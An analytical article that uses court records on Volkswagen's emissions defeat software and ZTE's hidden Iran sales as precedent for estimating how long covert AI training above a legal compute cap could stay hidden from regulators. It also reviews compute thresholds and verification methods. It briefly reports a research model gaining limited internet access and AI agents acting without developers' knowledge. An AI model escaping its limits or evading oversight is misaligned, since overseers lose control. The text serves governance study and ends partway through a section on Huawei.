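# Corporate concealment of prohibited activity from regulators as precedent for covert AI training

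## Hidden violations, covert AI training and the cases never found

Covert training means training an AI model in breach of a binding limit while hiding it from the body that enforces the limit. Companies have hidden other prohibited activity from regulators before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, sold American technology to Iran and hid the sales from the US government. Court records document both cases, with dates and names. There are no such records for covert training, largely because neither EU nor US law yet caps the size of the model a developer may train.

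Some American legislators have now proposed a legal limit on AI training. If a firm trained a model above that limit and hid the run, how long would it stay hidden? If the run were discovered within a few weeks, a regulator could step in while training was still under way. If discovery took several years, the firm would have finished the model and used it long before anyone outside knew. Older cases of corporate concealment are the most direct evidence on this question, but they are imperfect because they come from other industries and include only violations that somebody found.

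### What counts as concealment

Accounts of corporate scandals tend to run four kinds of conduct together.

A firm can break a rule openly, as an AI developer would if it announced a model above a cap and invited the regulator to sue. The regulator would already know about the violation and would only have to enforce the rule.

A firm's failure to report what the law requires may or may not be deliberate. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that Brussels had learned of some AI incidents from the press, although developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the companies had filed reports, and that they sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing. A missing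 report is therefore weak evidence of deliberate concealment.

A firm can give a regulator false answers. For example, a developer asked how much computing power it used to train a model might state half the real amount. One person can do this in one letter, but the regulator then has the letter on file as evidence.

A firm can also build a system that keeps producing false evidence to mislead the regulator, without anyone having to tell a new lie. Volkswagen's software was a defeat device, a vehicle component that weakens emission controls outside test conditions. In trade, a front company, a nominally separate firm that hides who is really buying, selling or shipping, serves a similar purpose. People have to design, pay for and maintain such a system, and any of those people could disclose it.

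Concealment is a deliberate act to keep a regulator from learning of a violation. False answers and misleading systems always qualify. A failure to report qualifies only if the firm knew it had a duty to report and chose not to. A case that began as a failure to report can later become concealment, because the firm must either confess or lie once the regulator asks a direct question.

Whether an AI developer lies or stays silent also changes what an inspector has to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates declared from undeclared uses of computing power. An inspector checks whether the developer's description of a declared run is true, but must first discover that an undeclared run happened, either in a known data centre whose workload figures are inconsistent or in a data centre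 that nobody has found.

### What a large training run needs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold in California's frontier law, as signed in 2025, is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's.

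Legislators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a crude proxy for capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that better algorithms and data keep raising what a model can do with a given amount of compute. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models each year.

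Nvidia's H100 chip is the usual yardstick for converting FLOP into physical equipment. (An H100-equivalent expresses any stock of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power.) One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 10²⁵ FLOP take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days, which is 2,900 chips working for 100 days. Power use is assumed to be 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. They also estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

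| Training compute | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (as for gpt-oss-120B) | 1,450 | 2 megawatts | $45 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $90 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $900 million |

These are rough estimates, and newer chips would lower the counts. They are consistent with what Baker and colleagues mean by large-scale use, which is thousands of AI chips for multiple months. The 100-day duration is a choice, though. A developer with more chips could reach a given threshold sooner, leaving outsiders less time to notice the run. A firm that owned 29,000 H100s, for example, could in principle reach 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days.

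This kind of arithmetic works less well for staff numbers. A training run needs people to buy the chips, run the cluster, prepare the data, write the training code and test the result. Baker and colleagues consider this workforce large enough to base three of their six verification methods on it (whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work). But secrecy depends on how many of these people know that the run breaks a limit, and head count is only an upper bound on that number. An engineer who maintains the cooling, for example, may not know what the chips are computing.

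### The legal limits in December 2026

The frontier AI laws now in force in the EU and the United States require documentation, disclosure and reporting, but none of them caps training.

The EU's rules go furthest. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of the most capable models must also bring in outside experts to test them, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. One duty in the Act as adopted bears directly on training. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to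 the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in early November.

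*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups said the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. If a developer understated its training compute today, the AI Office might have no independent way to detect it.

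In the United States, the binding laws on frontier AI come from the states. California's law, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, does not apply until January 2027. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. These dates come from Tam's legal briefing *United States*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. An audit of that kind could show that a developer lied about a training run, but it could not find the run illegal for its size.

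Congress has passed no equivalent. *Certified Safe* (2024) reported that any American firm could legally train a model of any size, and that position has changed only slightly since. The nearest thing to a cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House in September 2026. The House bill would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a system at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee when Hong Kong's The Standard described them in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Anthropic has circulated a milder draft under which a federal judge could halt a dangerous model's release or use, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic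 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what their effort on AI will look like. Internationally, a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP exists only as a proposal by Scher and colleagues.

One American rule is binding, but it restricts who may get the computing power for a large training run, and the training itself remains lawful. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives the amount as 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance", the measure used in US export rules. One H100 comes to a little under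 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions above, that many chips would deliver about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

The remaining limits are promises that six companies made on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and review by a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced target dates of the end of the year for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

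Companies have also paused training voluntarily. OpenAI slowed its frontier training in August, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and paused training of its most capable models again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. On 23 October it announced that this training had resumed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the resumption date as 1 October. If OpenAI had quietly continued training during the pause, it would have broken its word, but this would not have been covert training, because no binding limit required the pause.

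A developer in December 2026 can already hide that it has crossed a threshold and owes the authorities information. It cannot yet hide a breach of a cap, because no cap is in force. Sanctions and emission limits are outright prohibitions, so they match a future cap more closely than they match today's reporting duties.

### Four questions for every case

To compare an emissions fraud with a sanctions case, and either with a training run, one has to ask the same things of each.

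The cases differ mainly in how the firm hid the violation. A hidden product feature is a violation built into goods that outsiders can buy and test. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, for example. Hidden production is a violation in how a firm makes, ships or uses something, with no revealing product in public hands. Covert AI training is closer to hidden production, because a training run happens inside a data centre and outsiders have nothing to examine until the developer releases the model, if it ever does.

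The duration of a concealment is best measured from the first violation to the day an outside authority knew enough to act. News coverage may come later, and a guilty plea later still, so a count that ends in court overstates how long the violation stayed hidden.

An insider is a person who knows enough about a violation to expose it, which excludes most of the people who only worked near it. Court papers seldom list every insider, since prosecutors name the people they can charge.

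A hidden violation can be discovered through a whistleblower (an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it), an outside test, a routine inspection, a rival's complaint or an accident. The official account of the discovery can mislead, because an inspection that looks routine may have begun with a tip.

### The cases never found

Even perfect answers to all four questions would describe only the violations that came to light, which would introduce selection bias.

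Suppose 100 firms break the same rule, and over ten years investigators find 30 of them, whose violations had lasted three years on average. A researcher with access to every court file would report a typical duration of three years. If the other 70 firms carried on undetected for the whole decade, the true average is (30 × 3 + 70 × 10) ÷ 100, or 7.9 years, and it is still rising. If they each stopped after one year instead, it is (30 × 3 + 70 × 1) ÷ 100, or 1.6 years. The 30 court files would be the same in both cases, so the researcher cannot tell from them how large the error is, or even whether three years is too high or too low. A real researcher also would not know that 100 firms had broken the rule. Statistical methods can recover part of the missing information, but only with assumptions about the undetected cases.

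Even if other cases were never found, one firm that demonstrably kept a secret for eight years shows that a secret of that kind can last that long. The files cannot show how often that happens.

The same bias distorts the other answers. Suppose 40 of the 100 violations involved many insiders and 60 involved few, and investigators found 24 of the first group and 6 of the second. Violations with many insiders would then make up 80 per cent of the known cases but only 40 per cent of all cases. A reader of the court records would conclude that firms usually let many people in on a secret, when most of these firms told only a few.

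## Court records on Volkswagen's emissions software

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in a US federal court to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a 30-page statement of facts, the most detailed account of the case that the company accepts. The statement identifies the people involved only as Supervisors A to F.

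The fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, diesel exhaust gases that harm human health. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 with defeat devices in the United States (about 585,000 according to the plea agreement). On the road, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times. The usual worldwide figure is 11 million cars, while German prosecutors count more than nine million, according to cash.ch's *Abschliessender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*.

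### How the software recognised a test

US regulators measure a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a drive cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds that the regulators publish. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that checked whether the car was following one of these cycles. If it was, the engine ran in "dyno mode", with emissions below the limit. Otherwise, it ran in "street mode", in which the emission controls were much less effective.

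In the 3.0-litre cars, which used an engine from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, the software injected less AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, on the road than in the test. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), an English judgment on other makers' diesels, explains that AdBlue turns into ammonia in the hot exhaust, and the ammonia converts nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. With enough ammonia and heat, such a system can remove more than 90 per cent of the nitrogen oxides. Using less AdBlue on the road allowed Audi's cars to carry a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and to drive further between services.

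The statement of facts does not specify which controls the software weakened in the 2.0-litre cars. Engines in that family fed part of the exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and so reduces nitrogen oxide emissions. Cockerill explains that recirculating exhaust also tends to increase fuel consumption and soot.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some 2.0-litre cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in dyno mode on ordinary roads, which overloaded the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when they detected a test. They also added the angle of the steering wheel as a second check, because drivers don't steer during tests on rollers.

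During the repair, engineers had to tell two more people, both senior managers, what the software did in order to explain the failures. One of them, Supervisor A, had joined Volkswagen only in October 2011.

### From the design decision to the admission

Most of the dates in this sequence come from the US Department of Justice's statement of facts, and the EPA describes the two notices of violation in more detail. CARB is the California Air Resources Board, which approves cars for sale in California.

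| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2006 | An engineer warns colleagues by email that Audi's test-recognising software is "pure" cheating and unusable in its current form |
| November 2006 | Supervisor B, head of engine development, approves the device and tells staff, in substance, not to get caught |
| October 2007 | His successor lets the project go ahead after a contentious meeting |
| 2009 | First year in the statement's count of affected cars sold |
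| July 2012 | Two supervisors tell engineers to destroy the document that explains the software |
| April 2013 | Supervisor A authorises the steering-wheel check |
| March 2014 | Volkswagen employees learn of road tests by West Virginia University |
| Around 2014 | Volkswagen adds the steering-wheel check to cars already on the road, describing the update as an improvement |
| 1 October 2014 | Employees give CARB false reasons for the high emissions |
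| 18 August 2015 | Supervisors approve a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that keeps the device secret |
| 19 August 2015 | An employee departs from the script and reveals that the cars behave differently in a test |
| 27–31 August 2015 | Employees delete files after an in-house lawyer tells them to "check" their documents |
| 3 September 2015 | Supervisor D formally admits the device to CARB and the EPA |
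| 18 September 2015 | The EPA issues its first notice of violation, on the 2.0-litre cars |
| 2 November 2015 | The EPA issues a second notice, on 3.0-litre cars, and Volkswagen publicly denies the charge |
| 19 November 2015 | Audi concedes that the 3.0-litre cars have a defeat device |

Lower-level engineers questioned the device in autumn 2006, members of the emissions team argued over the project in 2007, and employees raised concerns again about the steering-wheel check. Each time they took the matter to a superior, who told them to carry on. The statement of facts mentions nobody who went to a regulator before August 2015. The plea papers barely cover the incentives and workplace pressure that explain why engineers went along.

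After outsiders became suspicious, Volkswagen had to work harder to keep the secret. A task force prepared answers to the regulators' questions, and in April 2014 it told a supervisor how much Volkswagen would be fined per car if the regulators found the device. Volkswagen also offered the regulators software and hardware "fixes" for a problem whose cause it already knew.

### What raised suspicion and what produced the admission

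The suspicion came from a study in which West Virginia University measured three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Two were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the official test. Regulators had missed this discrepancy through years of approvals.

A discrepancy alone does not prove that a car has a defeat device. Volkswagen told CARB that driving patterns and technical faults explained the discrepancy, and the dispute went on for 17 months. During that time, CARB asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own further tests.

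On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee admitted to CARB, "in direct contravention of instructions" from supervisors, that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. By then the regulators had threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, and the approved script was meant to win that certification. The statement of facts does not include the employee's reasons for speaking. CARB may have been close to finding the software anyway, or Volkswagen might have been able to conceal it for another year.

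The 3.0-litre cars give some idea of what might have happened without that employee. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not share the 2.0-litre cars' problem. Audi employees gave a false presentation on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day, even though it had suspected this specific problem and had access to the cars.

After Volkswagen's admission in September, the EPA announced on the 25th that it would screen cars for defeat devices. It issued its notice on the 3.0-litre cars less than six weeks later, but the notice covered only model years 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen officials later told the agency that every 3.0-litre diesel the company had sold in the United States since 2009 contained a defeat device.

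The road tests, the threat to withhold a certificate and the employee were most likely all needed to expose Volkswagen in 2015. The certificate mattered because Volkswagen needed a new one for each model year. A regulator enforcing a limit on AI training would have comparable leverage only if the developer regularly needed its approval.

The concealment lasted a little over nine years if counted from the start of the conspiracy in May 2006 to the disclosure to CARB, or about six if counted from 2009, the first year of sales in the statement of facts. The violation began slightly before those sales, because Volkswagen had to file a false application before it could sell the first car. The plea papers record no suspicion by any outsider during roughly the first five years of sales.

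### How many people knew

Volkswagen's guilty plea identifies six supervisors by letter. Four of them headed the engine development department at different times between 2005 and 2015, so knowledge of the device survived several changes of leadership. This contradicts the company's first public account, in which Michael Horn, then head of its American business, blamed "a couple of software engineers", according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*.

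The figure of about 40 people in the statement of facts refers to Volkswagen and Audi employees who deleted documents in 2015. It does not show how many people knew about the device while it was secret, because some of the 40 may have learned of it only that summer, and other employees may have known for years without deleting anything.

Another number in the statement could be misread in the same way. Between 30 and 40 employees attended a meeting on 15 September 2015 at which the in-house lawyer discussed the disclosure, but Volkswagen had already confessed to the regulators by then.

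Disciplinary records give a lower figure of 17. By the time of the plea, Volkswagen had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others. Some of the 17 had failed to supervise colleagues properly, and the company itself decided whom to punish.

German prosecutors have charged a wider group of people. When a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers in May 2025, 31 other people were still awaiting trial in four further cases, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. Prosecutors in that one city therefore believed they could link 35 people to the fraud. The courts have not yet tested most of those accusations, and some defendants may have joined late or known only part of the scheme.

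People at other firms also knew. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV, an engineering contractor, records the company's admission that it joined the conspiracy and describes its role as minor. One of the five people on trial in Braunschweig since April 2026 is a supplier, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Prozess um VW-Dieselaffäre gegen fünf Angeklagte eröffnet* (2026).

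The records support the claim that dozens of people knew about the fraud by 2015, but they do not establish how many knew in 2009. The plea agreement does not state that hundreds knew. It mentions hundreds of witnesses whom Volkswagen interviewed during the investigation, but they did not necessarily know about the fraud.

### Penalties and later trials

Volkswagen's criminal fine was $2.8 billion. The range under federal sentencing guidelines was $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. The US Department of Justice took about 20 per cent off the bottom of that range because Volkswagen had cooperated, although the company had not come forward voluntarily. It then deducted about $11 billion that Volkswagen had already promised to car owners and an environmental fund. Volkswagen paid a further $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Its US payments totalled more than $20 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch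 ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

US prosecutors also accused six supervisors of lying to regulators or destroying files. James Liang, an engineer, admitted in his guilty plea that he and others planned the software after realising the engine could not satisfy both customers and the new emissions limits. His account of the 2006 decision matches the company's. Former managers served long prison sentences in the United States, according to inSüdthüringen's *Neuer Dieselprozess*.

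German courts have moved much more slowly. The Braunschweig court treated the scheme as an especially serious case of fraud and put the damage at about €2.1 billion. It sentenced the former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years in prison and a former electronics manager to two years and seven months. Two others received suspended terms, according to RetailWire's *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Slammed With Prison Time Over $30 Billion Diesel Emissions Scandal*. All four have appealed, so their convictions are not final. In Munich, former Audi chief Rupert Stadler received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months, and cash.ch reported in 2026 that it had become final.

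A fifth fraud trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse the six defendants of knowing about the device and failing to stop production and sales. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, so a verdict could come more than 13 years after Volkswagen's admission.

### Other manufacturers' diesel engines

If Volkswagen was the only carmaker that cheated, its case is a poor guide to how firms generally behave. The largest test so far of whether other carmakers cheated too ended on 10 July 2026, when the English High Court ruled on claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars from many manufacturers.

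The trial focused on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. The owners alleged about 40 defeat devices. The judge, Cockerill, noted that they classed only about seven as software that recognised the test cycle, and that nobody alleged a device identical to Volkswagen's. Most of the others were settings that allegedly made emission controls work better in test conditions than outside them. The owners said, for example, that some engines cleaned their exhaust best within a certain range of air temperatures.

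The result depended on what counts as a defeat device. According to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary of the judgment, a device must sense some feature of the test and operate in order to make the emission controls work better during the test. It was not enough that the controls worked less well on the road. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the test's emission limits in ordinary driving.

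Under that definition, the court rejected most of the allegations. It found unlawful devices in three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026). The Mercedes device involved the engine coolant temperature, and Mercedes removed it in an update in December 2015, three months after the Volkswagen scandal broke. The judge found that it had not reduced the effectiveness of the emission controls, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). The Peugeot-Citroën device changed how the engine injected fuel. Mercedes disputes the finding against it, and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, says all its vehicles comply.

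The court also concluded that if a higher court adopted a broader definition, most allegations would still fail, but each lead manufacturer would have had at least one defeat device. Boursorama's *Un tribunal britannique refuse d'autoriser l'appel* reports that the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal in October, though they can still ask the Court of Appeal directly.

Volkswagen was therefore not the only carmaker to use an engine setting that responded to the test. But the High Court found nothing comparable to Volkswagen's software, which multiplied emissions by up to 40 across seven model years. The court chose the lead manufacturers partly for their range of technologies, so the three vehicles out of 20 can't be used to estimate how common cheating was.

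The judgment also suggests a limit to what outside tests can prove. The experts had access to the cars and their software, tested sample vehicles in the laboratory and on the road, and wrote more than 10,000 pages of reports, but the court found no fully satisfactory way to isolate the effect of a single setting on emissions. Volkswagen's cars were easier to judge because the discrepancy was enormous and the company eventually confessed.

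### What plea documents show and what they leave out

A corporate guilty plea is strong evidence for the facts it contains. Volkswagen admitted the facts in its plea under threat of a much larger fine, with its own lawyers checking the text, and gave up the right to contradict them later. Many of them are based on dated emails and meetings. The company also had no obvious reason to invent damaging details, such as a supervisor telling staff not to get caught.

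The statement of facts is an incomplete account, because prosecutors and the company negotiated its contents. Prosecutors needed only enough facts to establish the three crimes. The statement openly leaves out some of what both sides knew, because investigations of individuals were continuing. It also covers only American law, although most of the affected cars were sold elsewhere.

The largest gap is what Volkswagen's management board knew, because the statement generally uses "supervisor" for senior employees below the board. German prosecutors allege that Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, had learned of the illegal software by May 2014, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Acusado na investigação do diesel*. He has denied any criminal responsibility. The court has suspended his case because of his health, so a court may never rule on the allegation.

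Individual defendants also have reasons to give a different account. The four managers convicted in 2025 regard themselves as scapegoats, according to inSüdthüringen. Volkswagen's promise not to contradict the statement does not bind employees who defend themselves in their own trials. Testimony in Braunschweig could fill some of the gaps, but it needs checking too, since dpa-AFX reports that the hearings so far have led to more than 30 further cases against people suspected of giving false evidence.

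## Court records on ZTE's and Huawei's sales to Iran

In March 2017, ZTE pleaded guilty in a US federal court in Texas to conspiring to export goods to Iran illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement to a federal agency. The company admitted the facts in the US Department of Justice's *Factual Resume*, a signed statement with a dated list of shipments. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, has made no such admission. A jury in Brooklyn convicted it in November 2026 over its business in Iran, and Huawei expects to appeal.

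US sanctions forbid exporting American goods to Iran without a government licence. The ban also covers many American parts that a foreign company ships from a third country, if the company knows they are going to Iran. ZTE could therefore break US law by sending American components from China to Tehran.

### Two contracts and a front company with no history

ZTE began bidding for two Iranian network projects in early 2010. Goodson and Lincy (2017), in *Lesson Learned or Business as Usual?*, a report for the website Iran Watch, identify the customers as the Telecommunication Company of Iran, which had a monopoly on landlines, and a mobile operator called Tamin. The landline company's contract was worth about $130 million at first and later $160 million, and included a system for monitoring phone and internet traffic. Tamin's first order, for mobile phone sites, came to about $165 million.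 Both networks needed American components, and ZTE knew the US government was very unlikely to license them.

ZTE used a front company, Beijing 8 Star, which its managers called an "isolation company". Two ZTE employees had set it up in 2009 as a side business. ZTE supplied it with capital, took control of it and had it sign both contracts as a separate party. 8 Star was responsible for "third-party equipment", which mostly meant the parts that US export law covered. If the plan had worked, the paperwork would have shown ZTE selling Iran only its own products.

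The plan failed because 8 Star had never bought or shipped anything. American exporters did not know the firm and hesitated to deal with it, according to Goodson and Lincy. ZTE instead bought the parts itself, in bulk orders that covered its customers worldwide. It also shipped them itself, because it expected customs officers not to inspect a well-known exporter's containers. Its staff packed the American parts among ZTE's own products and left them off the customs declarations, but listed them on the packing lists inside the shipments.

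A front company protects the firm behind it only if suppliers and customs officers accept it as a real business. In September 2011 four senior ZTE managers, including the chief executive and the general counsel, signed a proposal to find better front companies, or "isolation companies". In it they admitted that "the risk cut-off is not effective" and that ZTE had sent American parts without licences to Iran, Sudan, North Korea, Syria and Cuba. The managers had to describe their violation in writing in order to hide it better, much as Volkswagen's engineers had to tell two more managers about their software in order to repair it.

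The US Department of Justice's statement gives separate figures for shipments before and after a pause of about two years. The totals below cover both customers.

| | 2010–2012 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who shipped the goods to Iran | ZTE | A second front company |
| Number of shipments | about 151 | 34 |
| Cost of all goods | $45.2 million | $24.8 million |
| Cost of the American goods | $23.3 million | $9.0 million |

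ZTE sent about $32 million of American goods to Iran over six years. Two shipments in July 2011 made up about 40 per cent of that sum, while dozens of others contained less than $1,000 of American parts. A customs officer who opened one shipment at random would probably have found very little of American origin.

### Resumption during a criminal investigation

In March 2012 Reuters reported that ZTE had sold the monitoring system to Iran. According to Goodson and Lincy, its journalists had a 907-page packing list for a 2011 shipment, and the list named products from HP, Microsoft, Cisco, Dell and Oracle. The US Commerce Department demanded the contract and the packing list, and prosecutors in Texas opened a grand jury investigation. The FBI served its first subpoena on ZTE's American subsidiary in August.

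ZTE brought some of the parts back from Iran and, in the summer of 2012, decided to stop sending new American equipment. It also asked every employee involved in the Iranian sales to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The shipment list shows that in the six weeks after the article, ZTE still shipped small consignments containing about $17,000 of American goods in total.

In mid-2013 ZTE's sales staff in Tehran began urging headquarters to resume business with Iranian customers, and invited a group of executives to see the pressure those customers were putting on them. ZTE had signed contracts with penalty clauses and given bank guarantees that it would perform them. The chief executive and executive vice presidents decided to resume, and by November 2013 ZTE was doing business with the customers again. The first new shipment of American parts on the list is dated 31 July 2014, about two years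 after ZTE learned of the criminal investigation.

This time a ZTE committee compared candidates for a front company and chose an established Chinese manufacturer whose parent company was listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. Goodson and Lincy identify the manufacturer as Far East Cable. It signed its own contracts with the Iranian customers, collected the goods from ZTE's warehouse and shipped them. ZTE removed its logo from the goods and the correspondence. The agreement between the two firms did not mention Iran and required the manufacturer to obey US export law, although the manufacturer knew that US authorities were investigating ZTE's Iranian sales. A check for new or unknown exporters might have caught 8 Star but would probably have missed a large manufacturer with its own export business.

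ZTE's lawyers then unknowingly misled the US government. At six meetings between August 2014 and March 2016, outside lawyers told prosecutors and federal agents that ZTE had stopped doing business with Iran. Senior managers had read and approved these statements beforehand, knowing they were false. The first meeting took place less than four weeks after the shipments resumed. An investigator could have correctly judged the outside lawyers to be sincere and still been misled about ZTE. An in-house lawyer also told the government in July 2015 that ZTE was obeying US law.

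The lawyers had also asked ZTE to hire forensic accountants, who searched its computer systems for Iranian sales from 2013 to 2016. When the lawyers requested wider access in January 2016, the chief executive told three senior managers that the IT department needed to hide everything about the later sales. ZTE set up a team of about 13 people to remove the data. Its systems deleted the team's emails every night, and each member signed a nondisclosure agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, then about $150,000. A reward for informants would have had to exceed that penalty. The lawyers gave the government false sales figures on 8 January and 18 March. The last recorded shipment left ZTE's warehouse on 29 January.

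On 6 April 2016 ZTE had its lawyers tell prosecutors that senior management had lied. The US Department of Justice's statement gives no reason for the reversal. A month earlier the Commerce Department had put ZTE on its Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from American goods, and then granted it a temporary exemption. ZTE needed American parts for its products worldwide, so it probably reversed because of the threat to its supplies. The threat had no immediate effect, since the lawyers repeated the false figures ten days after the listing.

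By the measure used for Volkswagen, ZTE's first concealment lasted 26 months, from January 2010 to the Reuters article. The second lasted about 20 months if counted from the first renewed shipment of American parts, or 29 if counted from November 2013. The second concealment matters more for a regulator because ZTE was already the target of a criminal investigation. The FBI searched its American offices in October and November 2014, yet the company kept the new sales hidden for well over a year afterward.

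### The penalty and the breach of the settlement

ZTE agreed to pay $892 million to three government departments, according to the US Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions*. The Commerce Department suspended a further $300 million, which ZTE would owe if it broke the settlement. The company accepted three years of probation under an independent monitor. The payment was about 28 times the cost of the American goods, though a fairer comparison is with the contracts those goods made possible. The Iranian contracts and orders came to about $520 million, even counting all the 2014 contracts as new business.

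Goodson and Lincy doubted in April 2017 that these terms would change ZTE's behaviour. They noted that the company had removed only a few of the officials directly implicated and had kept others who had probably known.

The later breach concerned how ZTE disciplined those people. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the Commerce Department that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials it had identified as involved. After the department asked for evidence early in 2018, ZTE admitted that, although it had dismissed four senior employees, it had not reprimanded the other 35 or cut their bonuses as promised.

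On 15 April 2018 the Commerce Department activated the seven-year ban on exporting American goods to ZTE that it had suspended in the 2017 settlement. ZTE announced in May that its main operations had stopped. President Trump said publicly that he was working with Chinese President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior leadership, and employ for ten years compliance staff chosen by the department.

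In this episode, ZTE lied about a promise that the regulator could check by asking for the disciplinary letters and payroll records. Nobody accused it of new shipments to Iran. The lie lasted about 16 months, and ZTE was on probation for part of that time. Promises made in a settlement are therefore weak evidence of compliance until someone asks for the documents. The list of 39 names is the best available count of the people involved, but ZTE drew it up and may have left people out.

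### Huawei's relationship with Skycom

In the Huawei case, prosecutors say that Huawei did its Iranian business through Skycom, a Hong Kong company it controlled, and told banks that Skycom was an independent local partner. Banks mattered because dollar payments often pass through the United States, where the sanctions apply.

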